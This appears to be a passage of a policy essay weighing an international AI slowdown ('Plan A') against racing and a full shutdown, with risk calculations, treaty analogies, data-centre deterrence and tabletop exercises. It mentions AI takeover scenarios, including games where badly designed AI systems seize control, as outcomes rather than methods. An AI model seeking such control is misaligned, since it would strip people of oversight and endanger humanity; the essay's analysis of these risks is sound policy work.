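These authors agree more on the order of the plans than on the numbers. Their highest estimate for Plan A, 30%, is below their lowest for Plan D, 45%, so they all consider a slowdown safer than a race. But they worked on the project together and share many assumptions, so they could all be making the same mistake.

### The chance that a deal holds

Governments can abandon agreements, so the risk under Plan A has to include what happens if they do. If h is the chance that the deal holds, r the risk of catastrophe if it holds, and c the risk if it collapses, the overall risk is

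h × r + (1 − h) × c

If r is Kokotajlo's 15% and c is 70%, the overall risk with a deal is 70% − 55% × h. If the risk without a deal is 50%, a deal lowers the risk when h is above about 36%. The 70% and 50% are invented values. With these values, a deal with an 80% chance of holding would lower the risk to 26%, and one with a 50% chance would lower it to 42.5%. A deal with a 20% chance of holding would raise it to 59%.

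Kokotajlo may have meant his 15% to also cover deals that collapse, in which case r is lower and the slowdown looks better. Lifland's 28% seems to cover them, since he was estimating what would happen if America attempted the plan. With these values of r and c, his 28% total implies that the deal has about a 76% chance of holding.

The record of arms control is mixed. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, gives two examples in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Another example, which he doesn't mention, is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970, though North Korea left it and built nuclear weapons.

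A deal could also fail while both governments still claim to support it. Astral Codex Ten gives an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and a calculation that a government using the other 1.5% for a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Cheating would get easier as chips and methods improved, because a country could eventually train a dangerous system on equipment small enough to hide. That is a reason to finish the safety research within a decade or two instead of relying on the deal forever.

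Critics often argue that hidden projects make a slowdown pointless. Kokotajlo replies that if a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's far larger companies could probably do it in months. Anyone who fears hidden projects should therefore fear the race even more. This is a good answer to people who want to race, because it raises the estimated risk of the default as well as that of the deal. It is less effective against someone who thinks both risks are close to 100%.

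The rules for settling disputes are another weak point. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each country would see what the other was doing, but has no procedure for deciding what they may do. Kokotajlo accepts that, at least at first, governments would bargain over each case with threats and concessions. He prefers this to a single world regulator, which could become too powerful. He may be right, but two governments that must bargain over every alarming experiment will have many opportunities to fall out.

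### What happens to the extra computing power

The calculation assumes that a collapsed deal is worse than no deal, with a risk of 70% instead of 50%. The main reason is that countries would go on building data centres during the slowdown, a build-up that the researcher Tom Davidson has compared to dry tinder. If the leading company were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and the deal broke down in 2033, companies would by then have far more computing power, and Kokotajlo thinks that year of progress might take a month.

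The proposed solution is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. China might build its new ones in Canada and America might build its own in Mongolia, so that either country could destroy its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's homeland. Each country could also hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose what they had built since 2029, and the race would restart from roughly where it had stopped.

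Davidson doubts that governments would carry out a threat to destroy a rival's data centres for cheating. A country that did so would expect to lose its own data centres, and by then much of its economy would run on them. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a country under attack has little left to lose by firing back. But a government whose rival cheated on AI could tolerate the cheating and keep its prosperity.

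Kokotajlo accepts that this might happen. He says governments would still destroy the data centres if they were frightened enough, and that if they were not, the danger would probably be smaller. That assumes governments can judge the danger correctly. Yet he also says Plan A is most likely to fail by regulators approving a dangerous system they wrongly believe is safe. The same mistake would stop governments from destroying the data centres when they most needed to.

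The 70% risk after a collapse depends on how likely governments are to destroy the new data centres. Suppose the risk is 50% if they do, the same as with no deal, and 90% if they do not. An even chance of destruction then gives 70%. If destruction is certain, the deal is worth trying however likely it is to collapse. If no government would ever do it, the deal needs a 53% chance of holding to be worth trying, rather than 36%.

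Davidson would restrict new data centres instead and let companies keep improving their methods. If the restrictions collapsed, companies would need years to build more computing power. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but points out that a data centre can be switched off, while a better method can't be uninvented. He also thinks that new methods are more likely than extra computing power to make AI systems behave in unexpected ways, and that the safest systems may need more computing power to run. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter suggested that heavy limits on computing power might be enough to gain 15 to 30 years. Another replied that this was one of about five plans that could compete with the published one.

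### Slowing down or shutting down

In the same discussion, one of the authors wrote that a full shutdown, Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A", the slowdown. They still recommend the slowdown, mainly because they expect a shutdown to collapse within about a decade. By then, researchers would have learned less about safety without more advanced systems to study.

Suppose a shutdown has a 5% risk if it holds and, like the slowdown, a 70% risk if it collapses. If k is the shutdown's chance of holding, its overall risk is 70% − 65% × k. The shutdown is then safer than the slowdown if k is more than about 85% of h, the slowdown's chance of holding. For example, if the slowdown has an 80% chance of holding, the shutdown needs at least a 68% chance to be safer.

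A shutdown may also have to last much longer than Plan A's deal, which must hold for about 11 years, from 2029 to 2040. A shutdown has to continue until people either can build superintelligence safely or no longer want to build it, which might take 30 years or more. The table assumes that both deals have the same chance of collapsing in any given year.

| Chance of collapse each year | Risk with an 11-year slowdown | Risk with a 30-year shutdown |
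|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31% | 44% |
| 1% | 21% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 14% |

The two plans are equally risky when the yearly chance of collapse is just under 0.9%. One breakdown in about 30 years, as with the START treaties, would suggest a yearly chance closer to 3%, though a single case is very weak evidence.

The yearly chance of failure may also differ between the plans. A shutdown (Plan S) is simpler, so regulators have fewer chances to approve something dangerous by mistake. But a new president would have more to gain by abandoning a shutdown than by abandoning Plan A, under which countries would be getting richer from AI every year and would lose much of that wealth if the deal ended. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he came to believe that countries could keep a shutdown agreement for decades.

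Supporters of a halt disagree with him about more than durability. The best known are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would wipe out humanity, whoever built it. MIRI wants America and China to lead a coalition that would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and ban research towards superintelligence. Its researchers believe these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them now, but accept that better methods could weaken them later and that the political will does not yet exist.

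Someone with MIRI's view would reject the 15%. They might put the risk at 90% without a deal or after a collapse, and at 80% even under a slowdown that holds, because people would eventually build superintelligence and get it wrong. A slowdown that was certain to hold would then lower the risk only to 80%, while a shutdown with an even chance of holding would lower it to 47.5%. On these figures, the shutdown is safer unless it is less than about 12% as likely to hold as the slowdown. The argument about durability therefore matters most to people who already think a decade of careful work would probably make superintelligence safe.

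Kokotajlo can reply that Plan A allows the second pause to continue indefinitely if the safety problem is still unsolved. The pause would then become a kind of shutdown, though with much more capable AI already in use. MIRI's concern is that regulators would have to recognise that the problem was unsolved, even though companies would have a strong incentive to tell them it was solved.

Supporters of a shutdown also need to explain how people would use the time. One commenter on the announcement suggested raising human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. An author replied that doing this for most of the population would take at least 30 years and probably more than 60. If that is right, the 30-year shutdown in the table is too short for this purpose, and a longer one would be more likely to collapse.

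### If superintelligence is not near

All these calculations assume that companies could soon build superintelligence. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) lists a plateau in AI's abilities among the possible futures for policymakers to consider. Others accept rapid progress but doubt its economic effects. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who considers economic growth of 50% in one year close to "science fantasy".

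Recent evidence counts against a plateau. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, and Kokotajlo points out that for years people have wrongly predicted that progress would soon stall. In *AI 2027*, his own group predicted somewhat faster progress for 2025 than occurred. It first put the actual pace at about 65% of the predicted one, and later raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%. However, rapid progress in coding or mathematics does not show that an AI system could overpower humanity, or that it would try to.

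People who doubt that superintelligence is possible within the next decade or so have less reason to oppose a slowdown than a shutdown. Let w be the chance that it is possible in that time. If it is, a slowdown with an 80% chance of holding reduces the risk from 50% to 26%, so the expected reduction is 24 percentage points multiplied by w. If the slowdown's inspections and delays do a hundredth as much harm as a catastrophe, it is worthwhile when w is above about 4%. If a shutdown does ten times as much harm as the slowdown, because people go without better AI for decades, and has a 70% chance of holding, it is worthwhile only when w is above about 39%. These harm figures are invented too, but a shutdown would surely be the more harmful mistake if superintelligence turned out to be far away.

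In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence, and call for reform of its institutions.

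Unlike the five plans, resilience would be useful whichever plan governments chose, and even if superintelligence never arrives. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI system. Kokotajlo's answer to terrorists who use AI also relies largely on strengthening the world's defences. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no realistic amount of resilience would save people from a hostile superintelligence. Kapoor and his colleagues give a good reason to spend more on resilience whatever else governments do. To rely on it instead of a slowdown, governments would also need to be confident that AI's effects will arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

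### What the tabletop exercises can show

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play presidents, company heads and AI systems. Most start a few months before companies automate AI research and cover about a year in six or seven turns. They usually end with superintelligent AI systems holding enough control that they could easily take over. In several games, governments agreed to shut everything down after a frightening incident, but usually too late.

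In about ten games, the organisers stipulated at the start that America and China had informally agreed to try something like Plan A. These games went much better on average, though not always well. In about two of them, governments restricted computing power without finding out what companies were doing with the rest. Researchers made little progress on safety, a new administration lifted the restrictions, and badly designed AI systems took over. In another game, researchers solved the safety problem, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

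Such games are good for finding consequences that planners have overlooked. For example, people who propose limiting computing power can now plan for a specific failure, in which the limits gain several years that nobody uses well. Players in the role of national leaders also sometimes agree to drastic measures that look impossible today. That is a reason not to treat an international deal as unthinkable, though real leaders have more to lose than players do.

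Like RAND's war models, the games offer insight, but they cannot show how likely these outcomes are. The person playing the AI decides whether it is hostile, and that choice often settles the outcome. The games that begin with a deal also skip the hardest step, reaching one. Some of the other games were part of the research for *AI 2027* and, unsurprisingly, tend to resemble it. Even if the ten games were a fair sample of real futures, three failures would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 7% to 65%.

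### Whether every alternative is worse

The summary of Kokotajlo's interview defends Plan A's 15% risk of catastrophe on the ground that every alternative is worse. Rejecting Plan A for that risk alone would be the nirvana fallacy, since the other plans have risks too. But a defender still has to show that those risks are higher, and the argument for this is stronger for some alternatives than for others.

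Their strongest case is against racing. They argue that a one-year rush leaves too little time to find and fix dangerous behaviour, and every author who gave figures puts the risk of racing well above that of a slowdown. Someone who thinks AI is easy to control would reject the figures, but could do so without inventing a new plan.

The case against Plan C is weaker. Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover under Plan C at about 20%, almost the same as the lowest figure any author gave for Plan A, 19%. The two figures come from different parts of the document and may assume different versions of the plans. Taken at face value, though, they would give him almost no reason to prefer Plan A on takeover risk alone, and he would have to rely on the authors' other arguments, such as the danger of war or dictatorship.

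The stories do not compare the plans evenly. Alexander explains that the Plan A story assumes America makes only good decisions while other countries behave realistically. In the shorter stories about Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because America refuses to let China check whether America is keeping its promises. A reader could conclude that inspections are better than no inspections without learning how Plan A would go under an ordinary government. Lifland's table is fairer because he estimated the middle of a range of good and bad attempts at each plan, but the estimates are only his own judgement.

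The authors themselves say Plan S might be better, and Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that bans new data centres. So it is more accurate to call Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of" than to say "every alternative is worse". Readers have also suggested options missing from the list. One argued that politicians who came to believe in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies instead of regulating them. That might make a deal with China easier to enforce, but it would also concentrate power in the president's hands, which Plan A is meant to prevent.

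### Adopting part of the plan

Even its authors doubt that governments will adopt all of Plan A, so it matters whether parts of it would help. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had begun with America regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. He thinks China would take the offer more seriously if America had already made some sacrifices. He also thinks slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies copy so much American work.

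In August 2026 the group published several proposals of this kind. For example, a government could require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers, or forbid them to automate research with their newest models. In September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research, and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race considerably. The government could write stricter limits as if-then commitments that would take effect once China accepted the same limits.

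On Lifland's figures, such measures seem worth having. Moving from a race to Plan C with domestic regulation reduces the risk of a takeover from 75% to 55%, and moving to Plan A reduces it to 28%, so Plan A removes about 2.35 times as much risk. A campaigner who could raise the chance of domestic regulation by 5 percentage points, or the chance of Plan A by 1 point, would do more good by working on regulation. She might not have to choose, because domestic regulation could also make an international deal more likely.

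Some parts of the plans are safe to adopt on their own. Governments can hire experts, protect whistleblowers, locate AI chips and develop better inspection methods without first deciding between a slowdown and a shutdown. *Radical Optionality* also includes several of these measures but recommends delaying restrictive rules, so people who disagree about those rules can still support the measures.

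Other parts could do harm without the rest, just as breaking up a polluting monopoly without taxing the pollution can increase pollution. If companies published all their research but nobody slowed the race, more competitors could join it. If countries agreed to slow down but let data centres multiply with no way to disable them, the collapse of the deal could be worse than having no deal. If a president adopted only the sabotage from Plan B, the world would face the dangers of a race and a greater chance of war.

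Politicians may not pick the right parts of Plan A. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that most people would never read the plan and would know it by a few ideas. The first four he lists are slowing down, making a deal with China, monitoring computing power and threatening to destroy it. Those four don't include open research, which Kokotajlo considers the second most important part of the plan. A government that adopted only those four might get the same result as the exercises in which the limits held for several years but researchers learned very little.
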